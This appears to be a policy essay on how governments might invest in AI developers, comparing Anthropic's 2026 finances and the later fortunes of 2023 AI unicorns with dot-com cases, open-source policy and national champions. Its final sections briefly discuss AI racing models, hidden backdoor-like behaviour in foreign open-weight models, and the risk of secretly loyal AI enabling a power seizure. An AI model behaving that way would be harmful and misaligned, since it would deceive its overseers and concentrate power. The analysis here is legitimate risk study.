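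Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, about a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

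Webvan, the online grocer that failed in 2001, also took on large fixed costs early, but it had almost no sales to pay for them.

| | Webvan, first half of 1999 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $395,000 | $17 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $89 | 3 cents (operating loss) |
| Large spending commitments | $1 billion | $895 billion |
| Commitments compared with a year's revenue at that rate | about 1,270 times | about 13 times |

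Anthropic can probably pay the coming year's bills even if it stops growing, but paying later bills depends on revenue it does not yet have. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised about $119.5 billion more from its IPO and a private share sale, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports.

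The British AI fund's original £500 million, about $670 million, could buy fifty stakes of £10 million in young companies. The same sum is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's commitments and would cover Anthropic's operating expenses for three and a half days. A medium-sized country can therefore afford to invest in many companies that build applications and tools, but it can't fund even one AI developer on Anthropic's scale.

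But the $895 billion overstates the cost of entering the market. Much of that computing will serve paying customers over many years, and a company that only wants to stay a few months behind the leaders needs far less. South Korea spends about $30 million per team on chips every half-year. At that rate, £500 million would rent computing for eleven teams for a year, but would not cover their staff.

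A government that wants only a financial return doesn't need to fund a competitor. Since November it has been able to buy any amount of Anthropic's shares on the stock market. £500 million would buy less than 0.05% of the company, but the stake would gain or lose in the same proportion as any other shareholder's. A state can also hold shares in as many listed frontier developers as it likes, even though high costs limit how many it can build.

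### Nine developers from 2023

A fair test of the two strategies requires a list of companies made before anyone knew the winners. IEEE ComSoc's *Generative AI Unicorns Rule the Startup Roost; OpenAI in the Spotlight* (2023) cites a count of 13 generative-AI companies worth at least $1 billion and gives valuations for seven. Rumage (2023), in *These Generative AI Companies Are Fueling Up for Growth With Fresh Capital*, adds two more that were raising money that spring, Stability AI and Inflection. Most of these nine companies train their own text, image or video models.

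| Company | Value in 2023 | What happened later | Change in company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | nearly $30 billion | Still private, raising money at $1.25 trillion | 42x, on paper |
| Anthropic | $4.4 billion | Listed in November 2026, worth $1.57 trillion on 3 December | 357x, at the market price |
| Inflection | $4 billion | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 | counted as 0x |
| Cohere | $2.2 billion | Worth about $7 billion in September 2025 | 3.2x, on paper |
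| Runway | $1.5 billion | Worth more than $3 billion in April 2025 | 2x, on paper |
| Synthesia | $1 billion | Worth $2.1 billion in January 2025 | 2.1x, on paper |
| Character.AI | at least $1 billion | Google hired its founders in 2024 | counted as 0x |
| Adept | at least $1 billion | Amazon hired its founders in 2024 | counted as 0x |
| Stability AI | $1 billion | New investors rescued it in 2024 | counted as 0x |

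The zeros are probably too low, because the large companies that took over these teams also paid licence fees, some of which reportedly went to investors. The two biggest numbers are also uncertain. In September, OpenAI wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion while investors were offering $1.2 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). It reportedly raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), but *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the full round was still open on 2 December.

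Anthropic's value depends on which shares one counts. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gives $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share. But AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, which implies about $2.1 trillion at the later price. The tables here use $1.57 trillion.

Early investors also earned less than the rise in company value because later share sales diluted their stakes. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. That round and the November share sales alone would have shrunk earlier stakes by about 14%. As a rough allowance, the last column below assumes that all share sales since 2023 have halved every stake.

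| Equal amounts invested in 2023 | Change in company value | If dilution halved every stake |
|---|---|---|
| All nine companies | 45x | 23x |
| OpenAI only | 42x | 21x |
| The three with the highest valuations | 133x | 66x |
| All except Anthropic | 6.1x | 3.1x |
| All except Anthropic and OpenAI | 1.0x | 0.5x |

OpenAI and Anthropic make up about 98% of the nine-company basket's value, with Anthropic alone at 88%. An official who invested everything in the obvious favourite of 2023 would have done about as well as one who invested in all nine. The favourite's value multiplied many times, but another company in the basket did far better.

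The short list of three did best, which supports Thiel's advice to hold a few companies rather than Othman's advice to buy widely. However, the third company on the list was Inflection, which investors valued at almost the same price as Anthropic. Less than a year later, CB Insights (2024) reported that Microsoft would hire most of Inflection's team after the company had struggled to make money from its chatbot. An official who wanted a single alternative to OpenAI could reasonably have chosen either Anthropic, which would have made hundreds of times the investment, or Inflection, which would have made little or nothing.

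It would be unreasonable to expect the next nine companies to return 45x. This list exists because generative AI boomed, and a similar list for a technology that disappointed might have returned almost nothing. The list also leaves out companies that were too new, such as Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company xAI. A government that bought the whole field once and then stopped would have missed xAI, which was worth $50 billion by March 2025, according to a Fortune ranking (2025).

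Both winners are also American. A British government that invested only in British companies would have held stakes in Synthesia and Stability AI. On the same assumptions, equal stakes in the two would, before dilution, be worth about what they cost. A Canadian government that invested only in Canadian companies would have held a stake only in Cohere.

### Does the leader stay in front?

OpenAI's valuation was nearly seven times Anthropic's in 2023 and two and a half times in March 2025. By December 2026 Anthropic's was higher. The technical leader has also changed. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o set the standard in 2023 and 2024 comparisons by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best public score on a long-running index on 3 December 2026.

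The order changed, but the two companies valued highest in 2023 were still ahead of the other seven. This favors a government that backs a short list over one that backs a single leader.

Free competitors are close behind both of them. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between a public closed model first reaching the same score and the open-weight model becoming available. Llama 3.1, from Meta, was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind in November 2026. A month later, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

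Epoch AI (2026) uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, even unintentionally, as the South Korean ministry feared its contestants had done.

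Even a developer with an eight-month lead has little time to charge extra for its model. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. At the initial rate, a task that costs $100 when it first becomes possible would cost $34 three months later and $1.34 after a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

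They warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for, so the figures are not exact. Investors may also be paying for part of the decline, if developers sell below cost to win customers. But if the figures are even roughly right, a developer's best model loses most of its advantage within a year, and the company has to keep spending to stay ahead. An investor in a leading developer is therefore betting that the company can build the best model again every few months.

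### What protects the leaders

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that falling prices don't have to hurt a leading company. Discounts and price cuts on new models cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, but its revenue grew by $5.4 billion. Customers bought far more, and presumably many moved to newer models instead of paying less for the same ability.

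Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat to the leading AI companies than they seem, because those companies' models are also getting cheaper at every level of ability. An open model has to beat the leader's current price for a task, which may be much lower than the price when the leader first managed it. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model in September was three points behind the closed leader on one index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supports open software, but the comparison uses an outside index and list prices.

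A large developer can also get computing more cheaply. Anthropic told investors that computing costs significantly more when bought at short notice than under its multi-year contracts. A new competitor without the credit to sign such contracts would have to pay the higher price or ask a government to sign for it. Since 2023, staying at the frontier has become much more expensive, although matching the previous year's model has become cheaper. PitchBook (2023) had expected research-minded start-ups to benefit because better hardware and software had made competitive models much cheaper to train.

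The leading AI companies may have another advantage, because they can use customers' reactions for training. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, describes learning from live user feedback as the first clear technical area where closed developers could pull away from open ones. The essay also predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work, so the leaders could dominate difficult tasks and still lose much of the routine business.

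Developers can also use their best models to help build the next ones, even before release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the published scores earlier with private models, so their true lead may be longer than it appears. If those private models speed up research enough, the lead should grow over time. The public record shows little sign of this yet. The best open model was 71 days behind in mid-2024 and 64 days behind in November 2026. But these figures might not reflect a change in the speed of research during the last few months.

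A government choosing a national champion has to judge which of these forces will be stronger. If the leaders' advantages reinforce one another, a domestic developer that starts late will probably never earn a frontier company's profits, however well officials choose it. If other developers keep matching the leaders' models within months, the domestic developer may catch up but be unable to charge much for its own. In either case, a late entrant has no obvious way to make money from general-purpose models alone.

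### Risks that every AI company shares

A fund that owned all nine companies on the 2023 list would have spread its risk less widely than it seemed, because at least five of them had money from Microsoft, Alphabet or Nvidia, which also sell computing services or chips to AI developers. Microsoft had committed $10 billion to OpenAI, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had invested in Anthropic and Cohere. Google led Runway's funding round, and Nvidia's venture arm helped lead Synthesia's.

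Investment between AI companies can make a boom look stronger than it is. When a chipmaker invests in a developer and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports higher sales and the developer reports a successful funding round, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If AI sales then disappoint, the developer buys fewer chips, the chipmaker has less money to invest, and both lose value together. The dot-com companies had a milder version of this problem, since many of them earned revenue by selling advertisements to one another.

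The developers also depend on the same equipment. Nvidia took in $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter of 2026, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026). TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, so a war or an earthquake there would hurt almost every AI company. Electricity is another shared limit. The International Energy Agency, cited in the same paper, expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. Owning an electricity company or a chipmaker might offset some of these risks, but not a general collapse in demand.

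Changes in investors' mood also move AI companies' share prices together. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and had fallen to about $95 by that afternoon. They dropped to $73.85 the following week amid a wider fall in technology shares, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December they had risen 61% from that low. At the low, the nine-company basket would have been worth 30 times its cost instead of 45 times, although little about the companies' businesses can have changed in two weeks.

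### Chips wear out sooner than cables

During the dot-com boom, telephone companies buried far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Most of it lay unused for years, and several of its owners went bankrupt. But a fibre cable can last 25 years or more, and engineers later sent much more data through the same strands by replacing the equipment at each end. The companies that built online video and cloud computing in the 2000s had cheap capacity because earlier investors had lost money on it.

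AI chips have much shorter useful lives than cables. Large technology companies usually spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years, and newer chips may make the old ones uneconomic before they fail. If demand arrived five years late, a cable with a 25-year life would still have 80% of that life left, but a chip with a six-year life would have about 17%. South Korea plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on GPUs for its frontier project. Over six years, those chips would lose an average of 650 billion won ($490 million) in value each year, whether or not the project produced a good model.

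Idle chips are not the problem at the moment, though. Anthropic is paying extra for computing at short notice because it doesn't have enough, whereas the fibre companies had too much capacity. The buildings and power connections will outlast several generations of chips, and an AI bust would also leave behind open-weight models. Anyone could copy these at almost no cost, though newer models would soon outperform them.

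### Is AI in a bubble?

Wang and Chen define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits can't justify, which usually means people are buying because they expect to sell to someone else for more. A high price alone doesn't make a bubble. Future profits are hard to estimate, so a company that looks absurdly expensive may turn out to have been cheap, as Amazon was in 1997.

Anthropic's valuation is as high relative to past sales as those of technology companies that went public in 1999. Its revenue over the last twelve months was probably between $33 billion and $38 billion, so a valuation of $1.57 trillion is about 41 to 47 times annual sales. The median technology IPO of 1999 was priced at 43 times sales. AP's higher valuation would put Anthropic at around 60 times sales.

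However, few companies in 1999 were growing as fast as Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue had risen twelvefold in a year. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the current price would be about five times the company's annual sales rate a year later, slightly less than the median for technology IPOs in 1997. If growth stopped now, the buyer would be paying 23 times sales for a company that makes an operating loss. Growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter, so assuming it will stay at 47% is probably optimistic.

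Wang and Chen reviewed evidence from across the AI industry in May 2026. Chipmakers and the biggest cloud companies had real revenue and high profits, and businesses were adopting AI quickly. But investment was growing faster than income in some parts of the industry, and private valuations were concentrated in a few companies. They cite a Goldman Sachs model in which annual AI capital spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of it. This conclusion is a considered judgement rather than a measurement, because the paper mainly reviews other people's evidence and proposes tests.

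They consider the large listed suppliers best supported by profits and are more worried about bubbles among private model developers, speculative data centres and application companies with thin profits. This is awkward for public investors because application companies are the ones a small country can afford to buy in large numbers. A government could spread £500 million over fifty of them and find that they had all built similar products on the same few models, and that little stopped a model developer from offering the same thing.

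Research on earlier booms found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower the average return. This is a stronger reason for a government to make sure it won't have to sell during a crash than to stay out of AI altogether.

### Which dot-com lessons still hold

The purchase date matters almost as much for AI companies as it did for dot-com companies. The companies on the 2023 list raised money when AI investment was weak. CB Insights' *Artificial Intelligence Report Q1 2023* (2023) counted 554 AI deals that quarter, the fewest since late 2017, and the typical late-stage deal was less than half as large as in 2022. By March 2025 there were 372 AI companies worth at least $1 billion, according to Fortune. An investor who put the same amount into each of them then would have owned shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose values have since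 risen about 8-fold and 26-fold. But so little of the money would have gone into those two companies that together they would have returned only nine cents for every dollar invested in the whole group, before dilution.

The case for many small experiments is weaker for frontier models, because a small investment can't fund a serious attempt to build one, but it may be stronger for applications. A start-up that rents its AI can test an idea this year for a fraction of what it would have cost last year. Goldfarb and his co-authors' advice to spread money over different plans matters even more for AI start-ups, because so many of them depend on the same suppliers.

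The frontier AI companies that raised the most money have so far done best, so the criticism of dot-com companies that tried to get big fast seems not to apply to them. Pasricha reports in *Behind the Explosion of Generative AI Startups* that when The Information's database reached about 100 generative-AI companies, they had raised $23.5 billion, of which OpenAI and Anthropic had raised more than $16 billion. This doesn't prove that the money caused OpenAI's and Anthropic's success, because investors may simply have recognised the two best companies. Inflection, which was also seeking up to $675 million in early 2023, did not succeed despite a large budget.

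Investors who wait for an AI company to go public miss much more of its early growth than dot-com investors did. Anthropic was worth about 3,400 times as much at its IPO as Amazon was at its own, so no buyer at the offer price can expect anything like Amazon's gain. A government that waited for the IPO would have missed a roughly 340-fold rise in Anthropic's value since 2023. To get the early price, it would have had to invest while Anthropic was still private, when Inflection had almost the same valuation.

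## What does a country gain or risk beyond the financial return?

Suppose a government puts £10 million into a start-up that gives its software away, and 5,000 companies each save £1,000 a year by using it. The start-up fails after four years and the government's shares become worthless, but by then the users have saved £20 million. If all the users are domestic, the country is £10 million better off. If only a quarter are, their savings come to £5 million, and the country loses £5 million overall.

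A profitable investment can also do a country little good. When a company grows by taking customers from other domestic firms, which economists call business stealing, the government's shares gain value while those firms shrink. Or the government may sell a successful company to a foreign buyer at a high price and later find that it needed the company.

### Which benefits stay at home?

| Benefit | Who receives it | What a foreign takeover can change |
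|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages and profits | The state where the staff work and the company reports its profits | The new owner can move staff or profits |
| Jobs | Mostly local workers | Senior posts may move first |
| Skills | The workers, and whoever employs them next | Workers may follow the senior posts abroad |
| Cheaper or better services | Users everywhere | Usually little |
| Security of supply | The country that controls the company | The country loses that control |

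Governments tend to overstate the tax revenue and jobs a company creates because they count everyone it employs. Most AI engineers would have found other well-paid work, so the country gains only the difference between the two jobs, unless the company brought the engineers from abroad or kept them from leaving.

Some of the public money also leaves the country immediately. South Korea plans to spend 83% of the state's contribution to its frontier project on Nvidia chips. Some of that money will return because Nvidia buys memory from Korean manufacturers, but most of it will not pay for Korean research.

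### DeepMind's British jobs and American owner

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014, and the laboratory stayed in London. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* puts the price at £400 million, while 1843's *DeepMind and Google* puts it at $600 million. The 1843 article reports that Peter Thiel and other early investors made a return of about 5,000%. A state fund that had invested on the same terms would have made the same return, but would have had no further say in the company after the sale.

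Britain kept a large payroll after Google bought DeepMind. DeepMind's British company spent £1.01 billion on staff in 2024, according to company filings cited in *Demis Hassabis should be knighted*, an essay on a personal website. It spent £3.4 billion on staff from 2021 to 2024, more than eight times what Google paid for DeepMind. The essay estimates that DeepMind and its staff pay £353 million a year in British tax, almost as much as the purchase price. That estimate is rough, and many of the staff would have paid British tax in other jobs.

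Control of DeepMind moved to California in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis, a co-founder, stepped down as chief executive in a restructuring that followed delayed models and several prominent departures. He became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in Mountain View, took charge of DeepMind. A Bloomberg columnist argues in ThePrint's *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026) that the move matters because a company's other valuable jobs often end up near its top executives.

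The columnist also points out that Alphabet has gained about $4 trillion in value since the purchase. Nobody knows how much of Alphabet's value comes from DeepMind, but if it is just 1%, that is about $44 billion, or roughly 80 times the purchase price.

Much of that value depended on Google's money, so blocking DeepMind's sale to Google would not have kept it in Britain. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes a rich parent company as the one thing that OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. The original £500 million in Britain's Sovereign AI Fund would have covered six months of DeepMind's staff costs at 2024 levels and left nothing for computing.

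A government can ask a foreign buyer for promises. SoftBank, for example, pledged to add jobs in Cambridge when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. The columnist warns that such promises are usually temporary or easy to get around. A state that owns shares could instead demand a veto over a foreign sale, but other investors would then pay less for their shares.

### How much do inventions benefit everyone else?

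Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated what a whole economy gains from research and development, including spillovers. They imagine a country that stops this work for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year of research spending but reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so its income is lower by one year's growth from then on. The ratio of benefit to cost is

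ρ = (g/r) / (x/y),

where g is the yearly growth of income per person, r is the discount rate (the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less) and x/y is the share of national income that goes to research. For the United States they use 1.8%, 5% and 2.7%. The permanent gain is then worth 36% of a year's income and costs 2.7% of it, so each dollar of research brings about $13.30 in benefits.

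This figure is based on the assumptions that the benefits arrive immediately and that research alone causes growth. A ten-year delay lowers the benefit to $8.10 per dollar, and a twenty-year delay lowers it to $4.90. Adding the cost of the machines needed to put new ideas to use lowers the original figure to between $4.00 and $5.30. Including better health and product improvements that official statistics miss raises it, to more than $20 in some versions. Jones and Summers consider about $5 a conservative average. They calculate that an additional dollar of research yields between $3.70 and $11.40, depending mainly on how quickly the returns to extra research diminish.

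The result depends on the assumption that growth would stop without this spending, which nobody can test. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that adapted the method, is also very unsure how much weight to give its own estimate. The $5 figure is an average over all research in a rich economy, so a government cannot use it to predict the benefit of a stake in one AI company. If the state's money only replaces private money, it adds no research or spillovers.

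Jones and Summers divide a project's total return into the private return and the spillover to others, and suggest that the two may be unrelated. If so, an official who is good at predicting profits would be no better than anyone else at predicting which company will help others most. Concentrating the money in one company would then produce no more spillovers on average than spreading it across many, and the result would depend more on luck.

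Spillovers also cross borders. When a small country pays for an invention, most of the users usually live elsewhere, but the country can also use inventions that other countries paid for.

### What is free software worth?

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to value open-source software, which usually has no price. According to The Decoder's *Study*, a news article about their work, they used one data set on the free code inside companies' products and another on the free code behind companies' websites. They estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that used a package had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. Companies would then have to spend about three and a half times as much on software as they do now. About 3,000 programmers, or 5% of those in the data, created 96% of the $8.8 trillion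 in value.

The $8.8 trillion is probably far too high as an estimate of what the world would lose without free software. Few companies would write their own version of everything. Suppliers would write each program once and sell it to many customers. In *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (2024), the software developer Chad Whitacre called the paper behind the figure fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts, and noted that the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, had sponsored it. However, the figure leaves out operating systems such as Linux, which lowers the estimate.

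Whether a country would gain from funding free software on its own depends heavily on the software's true value. Suppose the country has 1% of the world's users and pays the whole $4.15 billion. At the researchers' higher estimate, its companies would gain $88 billion. If the true value is only a hundredth of that estimate, they would gain $880 million, and the country would lose most of what it spent even though the world gained 21 times the cost.

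### What happened when France favoured open source

In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, Nagle (2019) studied a policy that cost far less. In September 2012, to save money, the French prime minister directed government departments to favour open-source software when buying new systems or making major changes to old ones.

Nagle counted contributions to open-source projects on GitHub and compared France with 20 other European countries before and after the directive. He also built a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries whose contributions had closely matched France's beforehand. French programmers made about 600,000 more contributions a year than the comparison predicted. Paying American programmers to write the same code would have cost about $20 million a year.

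Italy had passed a similar law a month earlier but never enforced it. Nagle found no detectable rise in Italian contributions, so a general European trend is less likely to explain the French result.

Anyone in the world could use the extra code, so Nagle looked for benefits that stayed in France. He estimated that the directive led to 23 to 42 more IT start-ups a year, compared with 229 founded in 2012, and raised the share of companies using open-source software by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points a year. These estimates are less certain because France also launched La French Tech, a national campaign for start-ups, in 2013, and a comparison between countries cannot easily separate the effects of the two policies.

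Nagle's jobs estimate is hard to believe. He linked 883 new GitHub contributors a year to between 42,000 and 90,000 additional IT jobs a year, or about 48 to 102 jobs per contributor. He argues that GitHub shows only a small part of the directive's effect, but a government should not rely on these figures when it decides what to buy.

### Is a shared tool a cheaper way to back every company?

A government could use the same approach in AI by paying for an open-weight model, a data set or a set of safety tests that any company may use. Giving 1,000 start-ups £1 million each would cost £1 billion, but once a free model exists, more companies can download it at almost no extra cost to the state. Officials don't have to choose which start-ups deserve help, though they still have to choose who builds the model.

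But a new free model is useful only if it does something that existing free models can't. According to the business school MIT Sloan, Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models achieve about 90% of the performance of closed models when they come out and cost 87% less to run. They estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model would serve them better. At the time, open models handled only about 20% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Their share is 69% in newer figures from Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models more easily than most companies, but many of them have moved to open models without government help.

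Private companies might stop publishing their models. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost to a model's owner. Companies that publish their models must be counting on later gains, and they could change their minds. A state would get more for its money by being ready to fill the gap if they do, or by funding work on languages and specialist subjects that foreign developers neglect, than by building another general model.

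Foreign rivals can use an open model as soon as domestic companies can. A state that wants to exclude them can instead offer computing time, as Britain and South Korea do, and reserve it for domestic users. But two companies can't use the same hour on the same chip, so officials again have to decide who gets it.

### Is a national champion worth a financial loss?

A champion that loses money can still be worth paying for as insurance. Suppose losing access to foreign AI would cost a country £20 billion, and the chance of this happening is 1% each year. Full protection would then be worth about £200 million a year, or more if the country especially wants to avoid such a large loss. But nobody knows the real chance or cost, so a company seeking subsidies can easily exaggerate both.

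Europeans worry that dependence on foreign technology exposes them to foreign law and to interruptions in supply. CNLL's *Contribution to the European Commission’s upcoming Open Source Strategy* (2026) cites both risks as reasons to favour open-source software. CNLL represents more than 300 French open-source companies, which would gain from the policy. A domestic AI developer would reduce the legal risk more than the supply risk, because it would answer to domestic courts but would probably still train its models on American-designed chips made in Taiwan.

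A domestic developer could also help the country bargain with foreign suppliers. If the state and its companies spend £5 billion a year on foreign AI services, and a credible alternative leads suppliers to cut prices by 5%, the country saves £250 million a year, even if few customers switch. However, free models already give buyers much of this bargaining power.

The argument is strongest for defence. Armed forces need staff they can vet and systems that work without a foreign company's permission. They can run a foreign open-weight model on their own computers, but they cannot easily tell whether its developer trained it to behave differently in some situations. For this purpose, a country needs a trustworthy supplier of military systems, which may cost much less than a developer that competes with OpenAI for ordinary customers.

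Those who favour wide adoption reply that a country gains more from using AI well than from owning a developer. Jones and Summers make a similar point about electricity and the computer, whose inventors may have earned little compared with what everyone else gained. A country can get most of that benefit without a developer of its own if its companies and public services can buy or download good models.

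But companies don't benefit automatically from a new technology. In earlier work, Nagle found that only about a quarter of companies using open-source software became measurably more productive, and these companies already had the skills and equipment to use it well. A government that wants wide adoption may therefore have to spend more on training and on reorganising its own offices than on AI itself.

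Supporting domestic suppliers can also slow adoption. In 2026 France ordered a move towards open-source and domestic technology that affects about 2.5 million civil servants, including a switch from Microsoft Teams and Zoom to a French service called Visio. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that the government has published no evidence that the move will make civil servants more productive. If weaker software wasted ten minutes of each civil servant's week, the state would lose about 19 million working hours a year. The government may consider independence worth the lost hours, but it should count them when it assesses the policy.

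### Do more competitors mean less caution?

A failed dot-com company mostly hurt its investors, staff and customers. Some researchers fear that a developer of very advanced AI could cause a disaster for everyone, including people in countries that never invested in it. If they are right, the number of companies a government supports could affect safety as well as profit.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out their assumptions. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

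Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.6. The rival will give up all its safety to try to win, because it considers losing just as bad as a disaster. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If a third team joins with a capability of 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

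More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the best two. The table shows the average chance of disaster when capabilities are random and every value in the range is equally likely.

| Number of teams | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |

These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. When teams' capabilities vary more widely, the leader is usually further ahead and can be more cautious. Less hostility between teams also allows more caution. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could choose twice as much safety with the same lead. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, whereas AI developers have so far kept overtaking one another and sharing the market.

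A team far behind the best two doesn't change the result. By this reasoning, most national programmes add little danger because their companies are not close to the lead. A country that spent enough to produce a rival to the leading developers would add more.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors race however large the shared loss from a disaster would be, because each fears coming second. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing to build it serves a country's own interests, since racing sacrifices safety and makes opponents more likely to race too.

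### The dangers of a single project

If competition makes AI developers careless, merging them might help. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain them without a merger. Rivals also sometimes make one another safer by examining each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible.

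Combining all the West's computing power in one project might give it a longer lead over China and more time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal Western models. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and one successful theft could expose the West's best work.

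Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. If a single AI project had no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice misconduct, such as someone secretly training the AI to be loyal to a small group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public and would work closely with the government. In the worst case, this could help a few people seize permanent control. Laws could limit the project, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power.

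They tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but stress that this is very uncertain. They could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, or if governments fail to regulate several projects. They also think that how well a government designs either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

A national champion in a medium-sized country would be much less powerful than the project Hadshar and Davidson describe, since people could still buy from foreign developers. But a government that owns a large share of its only serious developer would lose money, and perhaps prestige, whenever its regulators delayed a release. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a single project to basic training and safety testing, and making it share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. If there are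 several projects, they suggest requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model.
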